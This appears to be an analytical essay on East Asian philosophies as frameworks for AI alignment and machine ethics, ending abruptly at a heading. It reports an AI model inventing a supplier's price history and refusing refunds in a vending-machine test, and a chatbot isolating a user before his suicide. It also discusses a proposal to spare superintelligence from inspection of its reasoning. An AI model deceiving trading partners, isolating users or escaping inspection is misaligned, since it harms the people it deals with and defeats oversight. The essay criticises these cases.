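# East Asian philosophy as a framework for AI safety and machine ethics

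## The traditions, and what would make a framework distinct and independent

Philosophers, engineers and officials in several countries argue that Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist or Shinto thought should shape how people design artificial intelligence (AI) and how governments regulate it. Their proposals bear on both AI alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value, and machine ethics, the study of how machines could follow or apply moral norms in their own behaviour. The fields overlap but differ, because a system perfectly aligned with a swindler could help him cheat people, even though a system with firm morals might refuse his orders.

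Researchers differ over how much alignment involves. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a common definition, that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should match what its creators or operators intended. But scientists know little about what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so much research in practice aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Value alignment is more ambitious, since it takes human values or preferences as the system's target.

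A system can follow its instructions and still do wrong. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a language model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid for stock by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged the resulting amounts. It also refused refunds to customers. No real person lost money, but the model was pursuing exactly the goal its testers had set. Alignment researchers need to work out how to get from the words of such an instruction to what a decent shop-owner would mean by them. Researchers in machine ethics need to decide which norm against deceit the model should apply, and how it could recognise that an invented price history breaks that norm.

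### What counts as Western

People who speak of a Western approach to AI safety and machine ethics usually mean one that makes four assumptions: value is the satisfaction of individual preferences, right action means following rules or producing the best outcomes, a person is above all a bearer of rights, and AI is a tool for people to control.

The assumption about preferences is built into a common training method. Engineers show people two answers from a language model and record which one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices and turns its prediction into a score, and the engineers then adjust the first model until its answers score well. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation,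 and 79% never defined or described values. A high share of preference-based papers was likely from the start, because all four papers from which they began their search belong to the line of work that trains models on human feedback. The finding about preferences is still among the firmer ones, since their annotators agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles, but barely half the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing.

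Machine learning already rewards models for maximising a score, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature survey, accordingly finds that consequentialism, the view that outcomes decide what is right, has thrived in the field. The evidence for the assumptions about rights and control comes from published principles. In *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics*, Ziesche (2023) compares four overviews of Western AI ethics and finds privacy in all four and human oversight in two. Drawing on earlier comparisons, Ziesche traces the European Union's principles to individual freedom, equal rights and protection against abuses by the state, and China's to virtuous government, social harmony and duties to the community.

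Western philosophy is much wider than this. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, centers on what a person of good character would do. Care ethics, which Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed in the 1980s, starts from relationships of dependence, such as that between parent and child. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. AI researchers have made little use of these traditions, and the 2025 survey describes working implementations of virtue ethics as still at an early stage. The traditions still matter here because an East Asian proposal that looks new compared with utilitarianism may repeat ideas from Noddings or Aristotle.

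### The four traditions

Confucianism takes its name from Confucius (551–479 BCE), whose sayings and conversations survive in the *Analects*. Its central virtue is *ren*, humaneness or care for others. People acquire and express it through *li*, ritual and propriety, the learned forms by which people in given roles treat one another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucian philosophy, Chinese* (1998) suggests that one may class this as an ethics of virtue. Roger Ames, an American philosopher who has taught at Peking University, prefers to call it role ethics, since on his reading duties come from one's roles, such as child, teacher or minister. Confucians have also disagreed about human nature. Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, held that people are born with the beginnings of goodness, while Xunzi, in the third, held that human nature is bad and that only teaching and ritual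 improve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Confucius's own philosophy as "historically underdetermined", because readers can trace several coherent sets of doctrines back to the early period.

Daoism rests on two texts, the *Daodejing*, which tradition ascribes to Laozi, and the *Zhuangzi*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Philosophy* dates their outlook to between about 350 and 139 BCE. The *dao*, or way, is the course things take when nobody forces them, and *ziran*, "self-so", is the quality of whatever follows it. The corresponding ideal of conduct is *wu wei*, acting without forcing, often translated as "non-action". A Daoist religion grew up alongside these books, with priests, rites and a search for immortality. Its followers and readers of the *Zhuangzi* can reach very different views of a new technology.

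Buddhism began in India around the fifth century BCE, reached China under the Han dynasty around the first century CE, and spread from there to Korea and Japan. Its East Asian schools draw on scriptures such as the *Heart Sutra* and the *Lotus Sutra*. The doctrine of non-self holds that what people call a self is a changing bundle of bodily form, sensation, perception, mental formations and consciousness, with no permanent self behind it. Emptiness is the broader claim that nothing, including a goal, has a fixed nature independent of conditions. Compassion, the wish to free all sentient beings from suffering, guides how Buddhists put these ideas into practice. The schools disagree about what has buddha-nature, the capacity for awakening. In the eighth century Zhanran, of the Chinese Tiantai school, argued that even things without sentience, such as grass and stones, have it. Other Buddhists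 limited it to sentient beings, a disagreement that would also apply to robots.

Shinto is a Japanese tradition with no founder and no single scripture. Its oldest written stories are in two court chronicles, the *Kojiki* (712) and the *Nihon shoki* (720). Worship centres on *kami*, spirits that belong to a place, a thing or a person, and on purification rites and festivals at local shrines. Writers on robots often see Shinto as the source of what they call techno-animism, the habit of treating technology as having human and spiritual characteristics. Ziesche lists it among useful ideas for AI ethics but offers only what he calls anecdotal evidence for it, such as Japanese people's fondness for robots that remind them of manga characters. Scholars have also disagreed about what Shinto is. In the eighteenth century, Motoori Norinaga wanted to strip Chinese ideas away from an original Japanese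 way. In the twentieth, the historian Kuroda Toshio argued, in effect, that for most of Japanese history no separate religion called Shinto had existed.

The four traditions influenced one another. Chinese translators of Buddhist scriptures borrowed Daoist terms such as *wu wei*, Zhu Xi (1130–1200) rebuilt Confucianism partly in answer to Buddhism, and Japanese shrines and Buddhist temples shared the same grounds for centuries. Early Chinese philosophers also disagreed about impartiality, so the usual contrast between a relational East and an impartial West doesn't fit the record. The Mohists, rivals of the early Confucians, taught equal concern for everyone and judged policies by the benefit they brought. Mencius objected that people owe more to their own parents than to others. Their disagreement resembles a modern dispute between a utilitarian and a care ethicist.

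### Testing for distinctness and independence

A framework is distinct from the Western theories already in use if it poses a different problem or prescribes a different action in at least one case. Rewording an old problem can make it look new, so a problem is different only if it changes what would count as a solution. If "harmony between humans and machines" just means machines that do what users want, the problem is the old one. Showing that a framework prescribes a different action requires a case detailed enough to apply each theory, and a comparison with the strongest Western competitor. The vending machine's invented prices are wrong under almost every moral theory, so a Confucian objection to them doesn't by itself show that the framework is distinct.

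Ziesche's review is a partial precedent. It sorts ten non-Western concepts by their compatibility with Western AI ethics, and classes seven as fully compatible, three as partially compatible and none as incompatible. But compatible concepts can still differ, and comparisons between lists of principles seldom get as far as what someone should do in a particular case. For example, Ziesche cites the argument from the Buddhist idea of non-self that worries about privacy are unfounded if there is no personal identity to protect. A designer who accepted that argument would handle people's data differently. Ziesche then reconciles the two sides by having AI systems protect the privacy of those who wish it, which settles the matter by individual preference and leaves non-self with no effect on the design.

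A research programme's independence depends on whether its concepts, researchers, institutions and funding come from outside Western academia. A programme can be independent in some of these respects but not others, so each needs separate assessment. In *Alternative AI Philosophy*, Xie (2026), who is at the University of Minnesota, proposes Daoism as a framework for AI in education. *AI and East Asian Philosophical and Religious Traditions* (2024) uses *jeong*, a Korean concept, to think about chatbots that imitate the dead, and its authors work at universities in Canada and the United States. These affiliations don't weaken either argument, but they mean that neither article is evidence of a research programme outside the West.

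A hypothetical case shows that a framework can be distinct without being fully independent, or independent without being distinct. A hospital runs a chatbot that can read test results. A clear-headed woman of seventy-eight asks it whether she has cancer, and her son has asked the hospital not to tell her. A designer in California, funded by an American foundation, draws on Confucian ideas to argue that illness is a family matter and that a son's role includes carrying bad news for a parent, and so has the chatbot pass her question to the son. A designer who starts from patients' rights would have it answer her or fetch a doctor who will. A care ethicist would want the son in the room but would be unlikely to let him overrule her plain question. The Californian proposal is therefore distinct, but only its concepts are independent. A second designer, in Chengdu, is funded by the city and argues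 wholly from Chinese commentaries. This designer starts from *xin*, the Confucian virtue of trustworthiness, and has the chatbot tell the woman the truth. That work is independent on all four counts but not distinct, since a Western hospital would require the same thing. Confucians could disagree about which designer had read the tradition correctly.

Of the four parts, concepts are the hardest to judge. In *The East Has A Philosophy For The Future*, Gardels reports the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's view that Western instrumental reason has "colonized" the Eastern mind, so that Asia lost its old worldview just as that worldview became plausible again. If he is right, a scholar in Beijing with Chinese funding might still be thinking in Western terms. Gardels put this objection to Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology who argues for "cosmotechnics", the idea that different cultures can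 develop technology from their own views of the cosmos. Hui answered that better algorithms for a social credit system would still belong to the same single technological culture, and that the real question was whether Chinese thought could yield a new framework for progress itself, but he named no such framework. Sloterdijk's claim is too sweeping to settle anything about a particular proposal. Excluding concepts because of their foreign origin wouldn't work either, since that would rule out Chinese Buddhism. A more useful test is whether people can develop and correct a concept using the tradition's own arguments, without first translating it into someone else's theory.

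### The Berggruen seminars

One early organised attempt to apply the traditions to AI began in late 2017, when the China Center of the Los Angeles-based Berggruen Institute started a series of workshops for Chinese philosophers and AI scientists. The organisers asked how the nature of humans and machines was changing, what ethical framework should govern relations between them, which human values AI should learn, if any, and where Chinese philosophy should go next. The institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* describes a workshop at Peking University where sixteen scholars spoke, with the philosophers raising questions and the scientists giving technical replies. Such exchanges were rare in China, according to the institute's *Humanistic Machines*. At the meeting described there, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, worried above all about AI as a weapon, proposed a world political order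 based on the old Chinese model of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", with a global power to restrain dangerous actions.

The talks led to a Chinese book, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, in early 2020, and an English selection from it in 2021. The Chinese edition has seventeen contributors, according to the Berggruen Institute's press release, also titled *Intelligence and Wisdom*.

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song, who directed the center and edited the book, summarizes the participants' views for Western readers. Many shared familiar worries about losing autonomy and purpose. Confucians seemed the most alarmed, because robots that care for the old take over some of the family duties on which Confucian ethics rests. Yet Song found much less panic about existential risk than in the West, and offers three explanations. First, none of the three Chinese traditions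 places humans above the rest of nature, so a more capable being is less of an affront, and some Daoists could see AI as one more kind of immortal. Second, all three traditions treat change as normal. Third, all three begin from self-cultivation, which leads many Chinese philosophers to say that people who want moral machines must first reform themselves.

This is an editor's impression of a small invited group, and a survey might have found something different. Song also says the philosophers were calm partly because many of them did not believe that machines would surpass human intelligence, a forecast that does not come from Confucian or Buddhist thought. The contributors also disagreed with each other. Zhao called the endless advance of technology a dangerous gamble and wanted to stop work on any AI able to reflect on itself, while Gai Fei, who writes on Daoist religion, welcomed superintelligence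 as a possible aid to transcendence.

Of Song's three explanations, the one about self-cultivation comes closest to presenting a different problem, because it shifts the work from the machine to its makers, though an Aristotelian could say much the same. The evidence for independence is mixed. The concepts and most of the contributors were Chinese, and Peking University was a partner, but the sponsor was American, and the contributors included Stephen Angle and Robin Wang, who both teach at universities in the United States.

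## Criticisms of value alignment and the alternatives proposed in its place

The Berggruen seminars brought Chinese philosophers into discussions of AI. In 2020 Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented Confucian and Buddhist ideas to alignment researchers in a talk at an effective altruism conference. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many early alignment researchers came from it. Tan told them that their work drew on only a small part of philosophy.

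An imaginary conversation in the talk shows why this might matter. A user asks a superintelligent chatbot to make everyone happy, and it offers to put people in stasis and inject them with heroin. The user tells it to satisfy people's preferences instead, going by what they say and do, but it finds someone who can't bear to hurt animals and yet keeps eating meat. The user then tells it to go by what people would want if they thought for longer, and it works out that they would come to favour human extinction for the sake of other species. With each correction, the user swaps one theory of value for another without giving any of them more than a sentence of thought.

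Tan saw five tendencies in the field. Researchers expected knowledge to be stored in the weights of neural networks, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in symbols resembling language. They modelled people as learning from rewards, with little reasoning or planning. Like David Hume, they assumed that desire motivates people, which left little room for Kant's idea that people also act on commitments and principles. They equated rationality with maximising expected value, and they judged acts by their outcomes. Tan admitted that the list was subjective, because it was based on work highlighted by one newsletter and one online forum. Smart and colleagues' later count of preference-based papers supports part of it.

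Tan traced some of these habits to the recent success of deep learning and others to economics, computer science and effective altruism. Because the researchers had learned from the same few sources, their agreement is weak evidence that the habits are right, though this doesn't show that the habits are mistaken.

The talk's main Confucian example concerned *li*. In game theory, individuals' preferences come first, and norms such as driving on the left help those individuals coordinate. On one reading of Confucius, norms come first and shape what individuals come to value, because without shared forms, such as a bow or a funeral rite, nobody could express respect or make it intelligible to anyone else. If so, engineers who plan to learn each person's values and then balance them across society are starting in the wrong place. They would need to model how people take in norms through instruction,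 ritual practice and punishment.

Tan pointed out that the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds a very similar view. Tan had grown up finding much of Confucian thought pointless and oppressive, and Anderson's work helped change that. So although the proposal would change what engineers build, anyone who had read Anderson closely could have made it without reading the *Analects*.

### Whether alignment needs a theory of the good

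Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher behind the newsletter that Tan had drawn on, partly agreed with the criticism. He replied that the field would be parochial if researchers had to define the good and then have an AI maximise it. But he thought alignment required only a general method for building systems that pursue a particular task in the way the person who set it meant. Markets, governments and public pressure would determine which tasks people gave to AI, as they do with other technologies, and engineers working on the method would not need to address most of moral philosophy.

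Tan answered that a machine can't work out what someone meant without common sense, which includes moral and social sense. Teaching common sense to a machine might therefore be about as hard as defining the good. The problem is more pressing for personal assistants and care robots, because their tasks have no clear limits.

Shah replied that children acquire common sense without any theory of ethics, and that its effects are so widespread in human life that a machine should be able to learn it from them. Shah also thought that an AI doing a limited task sensibly could be slightly wrong about what is sensible and do little harm, whereas a small mistake in a definition of the good would lead to disaster if an AI maximized that definition.

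Suppose a son tells a care robot to look after his diabetic mother, and she asks it for cake. Looking after her could mean controlling her blood sugar or respecting her wishes. Shah could say that several answers are good enough, perhaps giving her a small slice and reminding her about her next insulin dose, and that none of them threatens the world. Tan could say that each answer is a moral position on how far a child may overrule a parent, and that the manufacturer, by choosing one, applies it in every customer's home.

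Events since 2020 favour Shah's view of how hard common sense would be to learn. Shah expected systems to pick up what people want by learning to predict large amounts of text, and language models largely have. A current model can explain why it is dishonest to invent a price history for a supplier. The model in the vending-machine test failed in how it acted, and it isn't clear that a better theory of honesty would have helped. But Tan was right that common sense has moral content, and Shah's method doesn't specify whose common sense to use when decent people disagree.

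Another reader of the talk objected that old texts can't contain solutions to problems their authors never met. Designing a goal that still works when the machine's model of the world changes, for instance, is a technical problem that needs a highly specific answer, and a sutra can be fascinating without coming close to one. The reader thought Anglo-American philosophy was no better and wanted philosophy developed specifically for alignment. The objection is fair against anyone who hopes to find an algorithm in the *Analects*, but it is weaker against Tan, who mostly used the texts to expose assumptions that researchers hadn't noticed making. Philosophers also often adapt old ideas to new problems, and even philosophy developed for alignment would have to start from existing ideas.

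### From preferences to roles

Four years after the talk, Tan returned to the subject with Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which disputes three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that human rationality consists in maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that an AI will be safe and respect people's values if it follows the preferences of one or more humans. Ou (2026), in a blog post with the same title, sums up the view they criticise as "making AI maximize human preferences".

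A preference only ranks options and leaves out the reasons, so a preference for keeping a promise over breaking it has the same form as a preference for tea over coffee. Some values may also lack a common scale for ranking them. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, requires a person's preferences to be consistent but not acceptable, so it counts a swindler with consistent preferences as rational.

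Tan and colleagues would align each AI system with normative standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the role negotiate those standards. In the vending machine case, the AI has the role of a shop manager, so suppliers and customers would negotiate the standards along with the owner. No supplier would agree to a rule that let managers make up what a previous distributor had charged. An honest owner's preferences would also rule out the lie, but an AI aligned to a dishonest owner's preferences would lie for him, while one bound to the role's standards would not.

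Confucian ethics also starts from roles, but a Confucian role comes with its duties already set, and a son doesn't negotiate what he owes his mother. Standards that get their authority from the agreement of those they affect are closer to Scanlon's contractualism. By 2024 Tan's case against the field rested mainly on Western arguments. It also inherited a difficulty from them, since the people who most need a role's protection, such as a supplier's employees or a patient with dementia, are often the least able to take part in negotiations.

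### Zhao Tingyang's argument that alignment is dangerous

Tan wanted researchers to understand human values better, but Zhao Tingyang, the philosopher who proposed a *tianxia* world order at the Berggruen meeting, doubts that anyone should give those values to a machine. Li (2025), a reporter for *China Youth Daily*, describes a forum at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 23 June 2025 where Zhao opened by asking whether AI needs to align with humans at all. The audience laughed when he said that people have done all the bad things on earth, while other creatures have never done harm beyond their biological needs.

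The Shanghai news outlet *The Paper* published an edited transcript on 4 July under a title that means "The Ethical and Thinking Limits of AI". The central passage, which nfultz (2026) quotes in English in a forum post, contains this argument:

1. Human nature is selfish, greedy and cruel.
2. An AI that people aligned with human nature and values could learn to imitate them.
3. AI doesn't have the selfish genes of carbon-based life, so left to itself it is closer to being good by nature.
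4. An AI that imitated humans could therefore become a dangerous subject, and trying to align it carries "a risk of human species suicide".

Zhao presents this as a risk, not a certainty. *What's left for us after AI* (Bertrand, 2026) quotes him as writing that making AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake".

The argument depends on treating human values and human conduct as the same thing, but people can act against their values, as when someone who values honesty tells a lie. Zhao's list of crimes is a record of conduct. He also remarks that almost all religions tell people to restrain their desires, which is evidence that people's values condemn much of what they do. An AI that adopted those values without the conduct would follow them more strictly than its makers do.

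Zhao reasons from the average person to the ideal, and concludes that human values are as bad as human behaviour. In *AI无法取代人，是一种“修辞性的安慰”吗* ("Is it just 'rhetorical comfort' to say that AI cannot replace people?"), Xu (2026) criticises other writers for the opposite mistake. Xu argues that when Aristotle and Kant wrote about human ends, they meant the ends of people who had fully developed their capacities. People who now praise "human purposes" in discussions of AI apply that ideal to everyone, including addicts, thieves and influencers who make a living from hatred.

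A follower of Xunzi could answer from within the Chinese tradition, accepting everything Zhao says about human nature but still wanting to align AI with what people have become through teaching and ritual. Some Chinese researchers already choose their target in a similar spirit. Gan and Peng would align AI with values on which all humanity agrees, above all natural justice, and not with users' instructions, preferences, desires and personal values, or the values of particular communities.

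Zhao's worry is more convincing when engineers infer values from behaviour. A system that learned what people care about from what they buy, click and get away with would pick up a good deal of greed. But that kind of imitation starts before alignment. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, including the lying and cruelty in it, and only afterwards train it to refuse some requests and behave honestly. Without the later stage, the model would still imitate that writing but would lack this restraint.

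The claim that AI is close to innocent by nature is weaker still. Li reports Zhao as saying that AI should be safe if people don't incite it to commit crimes. Yet a machine can do harm without being greedy. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI has no selfish genes, but it has the goal of making paperclips and the power to pursue it, so it takes apart everything on earth, including people, for raw material.

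Zhao doesn't put much faith in AI ethics either. He argues that people forget their principles when they see a profit, and that rules that fail to bind people are unlikely to bind machines. He thinks what matters is whether humans keep the ability to control AI. In his view they have it now because they understand both themselves and the machines, but they would lose that advantage to an AI whose abilities far exceeded theirs. In practice he is close to Shah, because neither wants to load human values into the machine. But if people are as selfish and cruel as Zhao says, an AI under their full control is frightening too, and his argument offers no protection from whoever controls it.

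Earlier at the same forum, Andrew Yao, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, had called alignment and ways of testing it an urgent priority, though he had more confidence in systems that mathematicians could prove safe. nfultz complains that alignment specialists writing in English neither cited Zhao nor tried to rebut him. Other English-language writing has introduced Zhao's work but not yet debated it. Ding's *The Bostrom of China* is a newsletter issue devoted to a translation of an earlier Zhao essay on superintelligence, and Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao* reviews Zhao's 2022 book.

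### Value symbiosis and co-alignment

Other Chinese critics have tried to describe what should replace alignment. *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xia, 2025) starts from the difficulty about common sense that divided Tan and Shah. Xia argues that engineers either write values into a machine as explicit representations or have it learn them from behaviour. Both methods miss much of what people value, because a machine without common sense can't tell what matters in a situation. Xia thinks a machine could acquire that sense by having a body, acting in the world and forming its own values from the bottom up. But those values might be hostile to people and threaten their survival.

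Xia therefore proposes "value symbiosis" instead of requiring the machine's values to match human ones. In Chinese and Japanese writing on AI, symbiosis means lasting coexistence in which humans and AI adapt to each other. Xia's version requires mutual benefit, meaning that each side gains from living with the other, and mutual recognition, meaning that each accepts the other as having values of its own.

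Replacing value alignment with value symbiosis would change what people do. If a care robot came to value quiet and started to discourage visitors, value alignment would imply that it had a fault and that its makers should retrain it. Under value symbiosis, they would first look for an arrangement that suits both the robot and the person in its care, perhaps allowing visits only in the afternoon. An old woman who wanted to see her grandchildren in the morning might reasonably ask why a machine's preference for quiet should count against her. To answer her, Xia would need to explain what makes something good for a machine, and whose interests take priority when no arrangement suits both.

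The argument for building such machines is also somewhat weaker than it was when Xia submitted the article in March 2024. Language models have learned a lot of common sense without having bodies. If machines can understand human values without forming their own, their makers have less reason to take the risk that symbiosis is meant to manage.

Yi Zeng, who studies AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke after Zhao at the Tsinghua forum. According to Li, he agreed that aligning AI towards humans was wrong and called for "super co-alignment", in which people and superintelligent machines would build a shared society. It would also include animals and artificial creatures modelled on dogs and plants. He said that human values would have to evolve along with the machines, and that he was worried about slow progress in people, not in AI.

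Zeng asked, for example, whether a superintelligence that had done humans no harm might be entitled to privacy. Developers now look for signs of deception by reading what a model writes while it reasons and by examining its internal workings. If they accepted Zeng's suggestion, they would have to give up this safety practice in at least some cases. This is a problem because they would need to look inside the system to find out whether it was planning harm.

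Zeng also imagined people telling a superintelligence that it should protect them because they made it. It might reply that it sees people as people see ants, which they have never protected. He meant this as a reason for people to improve, much as the philosophers at the Berggruen seminars wanted the makers of moral machines to reform themselves first. But people could become kind to ants without giving the machine any reason to be kind to people. Zeng hopes that a superintelligence might be exceptionally altruistic, and when a student of Buddhism asked him whether an AI could become a buddha, he thought it was not impossible. Co-alignment relies on that hope wherever the machine is too strong to need human cooperation, and mutual benefit in Xia's sense has the same weakness.

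Two-way alignment also has advocates outside China. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, a column in an American magazine, Degroot (2026) argues that AI should fit human needs and that humanity should also align itself with AI's needs. Sun (2026), writing in Chinese, develops the idea further by treating humans and AI as two subjects in balance. Sun asks how far the two can match in identity, the foundations of their thinking and their life cycles before anyone tries to align their values.

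### Intelligent contracts

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai have tried to turn coexistence into a working procedure. Their report for that year's World AI Conference, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, proposes "intelligent contracts" between people and artificial superintelligence (ASI).

Yang and colleagues begin by criticising the usual idea of risk as an event with a probability and a severity. Their counterexample is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who formed an emotional bond with Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and took his own life two months later. His father sued Google. According to their report, the danger grew out of the relationship itself as the chatbot drew him away from the people around him. They call this a "spherical risk", after Peter Sloterdijk, who describes human life as taking place inside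 shared spaces that form the people in them, from the "bubble" of a couple to the "globe" of a nation.

Their contract draws on several older ones. They take from Thomas Hobbes the idea that people give up some liberty to a sovereign in return for order, and they warn that superintelligent systems controlled by large companies could become that sovereign. They compare humanity, which trades its judgement and responsibility for productivity, to Goethe's Faust, who trades his soul for supernatural power. They use Scanlon's account of blame to give people standing to condemn a harmful system along with its owners, developers and operators. They also distinguish the "positive" contract they want from a "negative" one, which parties sign out of necessity and leave once they are strong enough.

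In operation the system would go through five stages. It monitors its own conversations for signs of moral uncertainty. It then measures "friction", by comparing how well two models predict the incoming text, the working model and a reference model. Each model's loss is high when it gave a low probability to the words that came. The system adds up the differences and stops acting when

Σ (Lₜ − Rₜ) > τ

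where Lₜ is the working model's loss on the t-th piece of text, Rₜ is the reference model's, and τ is a limit that people have set. Next it isolates the conflict with a four-valued logic, in which a statement may be true, false, both or neither. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine with two incompatible orders could derive any action from them. Marking the conflict as "both" prevents that. A language model then writes up the problem for a standing committee of philosophers, lawyers and AI scientists, with some public participation. The committee rules, and its ruling goes back into the system as a new axiom.

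In one of the report's own examples, a machine has to break down a door to rescue someone, but a rule protecting property forbids it. Under the proposal, the system marks the conflict, suspends itself and waits for people to step in. Almost any moral theory, Confucian or Western, would instead require it to break down the door, and the delay could kill the person inside.

Measuring surprise also seems a poor way to find moral trouble. An unfamiliar dialect or an odd poem may score high on surprise without raising any moral question, while a common fraud may be easy to predict. The invented price history in the vending-machine test is an old haggling trick, so the friction score would probably stay low. It would probably stay low in a case like Gavalas's too, because each new message would become more predictable to the working model after weeks of affectionate conversation. Yang and colleagues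 set a target of catching over 90% of moral conflicts, but nobody could calculate that figure without a separate, reliable way of recognising them.

It is also unclear who the other party to the contract is. The paper describes ASI as a new kind of agent, but it also states that AI does not qualify as a subject in law or ethics, and it reserves the final decision for the human committee. The proposed system is closer to a supervised employee with a duty to report problems. Such a system may be sensible to build, but it doesn't need a theory of contracts between humans and machines.

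### From alignment to deliberation

Yang and colleagues list value alignment, along with privacy, among the problems that engineering can solve. Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, calls value alignment a pseudo-concept. Wang had defended the concept two years earlier and changed position partly because OpenAI closed its team for aligning superintelligence within a year of announcing it. The closure is evidence about OpenAI's priorities and can't show that the concept is incoherent, but Wang offers three further arguments that it is.

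Wang first argues, following Isaiah Berlin, that liberty, equality, security and other ultimate values conflict and that nobody can reduce them to a single scale. John Rawls hoped that people could still agree on principles of justice if they chose them without knowing their own place in society. Wang answers that AI companies have only executives and contractors, not Rawls's free and equal parties. Second, a few firms on the American West Coast write values for all of humanity, which Wang calls "value ghostwriting". Finally, while developers train models on human values, the models change how their users write and judge, so the values developers are trying to match keep changing.

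The last of these is the most original, and it creates a problem for any method that learns values from people who already talk to AI every day. The argument from Berlin proves less than Wang wants. People who rank liberty and equality differently still agree on laws against fraud, and an AI can follow those laws without a common scale for all values. Berlin's pluralism counts against maximising a single score, as Tan and colleagues also argue, but not against more modest kinds of alignment.

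Wang would replace alignment with deliberation, in which the people affected keep working out the goal together and revise it as circumstances change. In Wang's view, this requires four reversals. People should drop words such as "superintelligence" from public debate and concentrate on problems they can already observe. Anyone who publishes a document that claims to state human values should name its authors, say who took part and explain how it settles conflicts. Sociologists, teachers and clinical psychologists, rather than engineers, should lead research into how AI changes people. Companies should publish their alignment spending in a form that auditors can check.

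The rule about naming authors is the most practical because a regulator could adopt it immediately. Zilan Qian, who published the English translation, objects to the first reversal, arguing that policy takes time to make and has to anticipate what AI will be able to do. She also finds the essay too harsh on alignment researchers, whose work she considers real and important.

Deliberation can't replace alignment, however. Suppose that shopkeepers, suppliers and customers meet and agree that an AI manager must never invent prices. They have chosen the goal, but somebody still has to get the machine to obey, which is alignment in Shah's sense. Wang also wants every stakeholder present. For a system with hundreds of millions of users, that means choosing representatives, which again raises the question of who may speak for humanity.

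### Where the concepts come from

Most of these critics work in China, but their arguments draw heavily on Western thought.

| Proposal | Chinese traditions and thinkers | Western authors and fields |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's talk | *Li*; Buddhist teaching on conventional truth | Anderson on valuing; analytic work on revising concepts |
| Zhao's critique | The old dispute over whether human nature is good | The selfish gene; the subject and its "other" |
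| Value symbiosis, Xia | No classical concept in the main steps | Embodied and enactive cognition; recognition, a theme from Hegel |
| Zeng's co-alignment | Buddhahood; an echo of the "great unity" of all under heaven, as Li hears it | Superintelligence; "superalignment", OpenAI's term |
| Intelligent contracts, Yang and colleagues | Living philosophers, including Zhao on events that change how humans exist | Sloterdijk, Hobbes, Goethe, Scanlon |
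| Deliberation, Wang | None in the main argument | Berlin, Rawls, Bruce Schneier on security theatre |

Some of the proposed alternatives have both Asian and Western origins. Enactive cognition, the idea that a mind takes shape through a body's activity in the world, entered cognitive science partly through Western researchers who were reading Buddhist philosophy. Indian Buddhists reasoned with the options true, false, both and neither many centuries before modern logicians built four-valued systems, although Yang and colleagues do not draw on this precedent when they describe their design. The Chinese edition of their report, from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), leaves the final decision to human *shangtan*, the term Chinese philosophers use for the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's "discourse".

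Xia has funding from China's National Social Science Fund and published in a Chinese journal, Yang's group works at a Chinese university, and Wang works for a Chinese company. Their work is therefore independent of Western academia in its researchers and institutions, and in Xia's case its funding, but most of its concepts come from there. Yang and colleagues take even their central idea of risk from Sloterdijk. The critic who used the *Analects* most was a student at MIT.

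## Confucian roles, rites and self-cultivation as norms for machines

Tan and colleagues wanted an AI's social role to determine its standards, and left the people affected to negotiate them. Writers on Confucian robot ethics also start from roles, but they think most of the duties come with the relationship. The machine works out its relationship to the person it is dealing with and what anyone in its position would owe that person. It then acts in a way that suits the relationship, and objects if the other party fails in his own duties. Suppose a boy asks a tutoring robot to write his essay. As his teacher, the robot owes him an education, so it asks him what he thought of the book instead. If he hands in a copied essay anyway, the robot tells him in private that he has cheated. The privacy is part of *li*. The same criticism in front of the class would be just as true, but it would humiliate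 him and probably teach him less.

Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, sketch how engineers might program this. Early Confucians recognised five basic relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, elder and younger sibling, ruler and minister, and friend and friend. Williams and colleagues think that only friendship clearly suits a robot, and they replace the rest with owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, and teammates. A norm then has the form

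R ∧ C ⇒ A

where R is a set of roles, C the circumstances and A the action that suits them. If X is a police officer and Y a driver (R), and X is on duty while Y is speeding (C), then X can give Y a ticket (A). Roles come in pairs, so if X teaches a course and Y takes it, the program infers both that X is Y's teacher and that Y is X's student. Since a robot can be wrong about any of this, each part of the norm carries a lower and an upper bound on its probability. A robot that has heard half of a phone call might put the chance that its owner is in trouble anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and wait to hear more before acting.

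The formula includes a duty but doesn't specify what it is. Williams and colleagues would let designers use utilitarian calculation, for instance, or a list of moral rules to decide which actions are benevolent in a given role. A robot built that way would use Confucian categories to classify its relationships and a Western theory to decide how to act in them.

### Liu's seven rules

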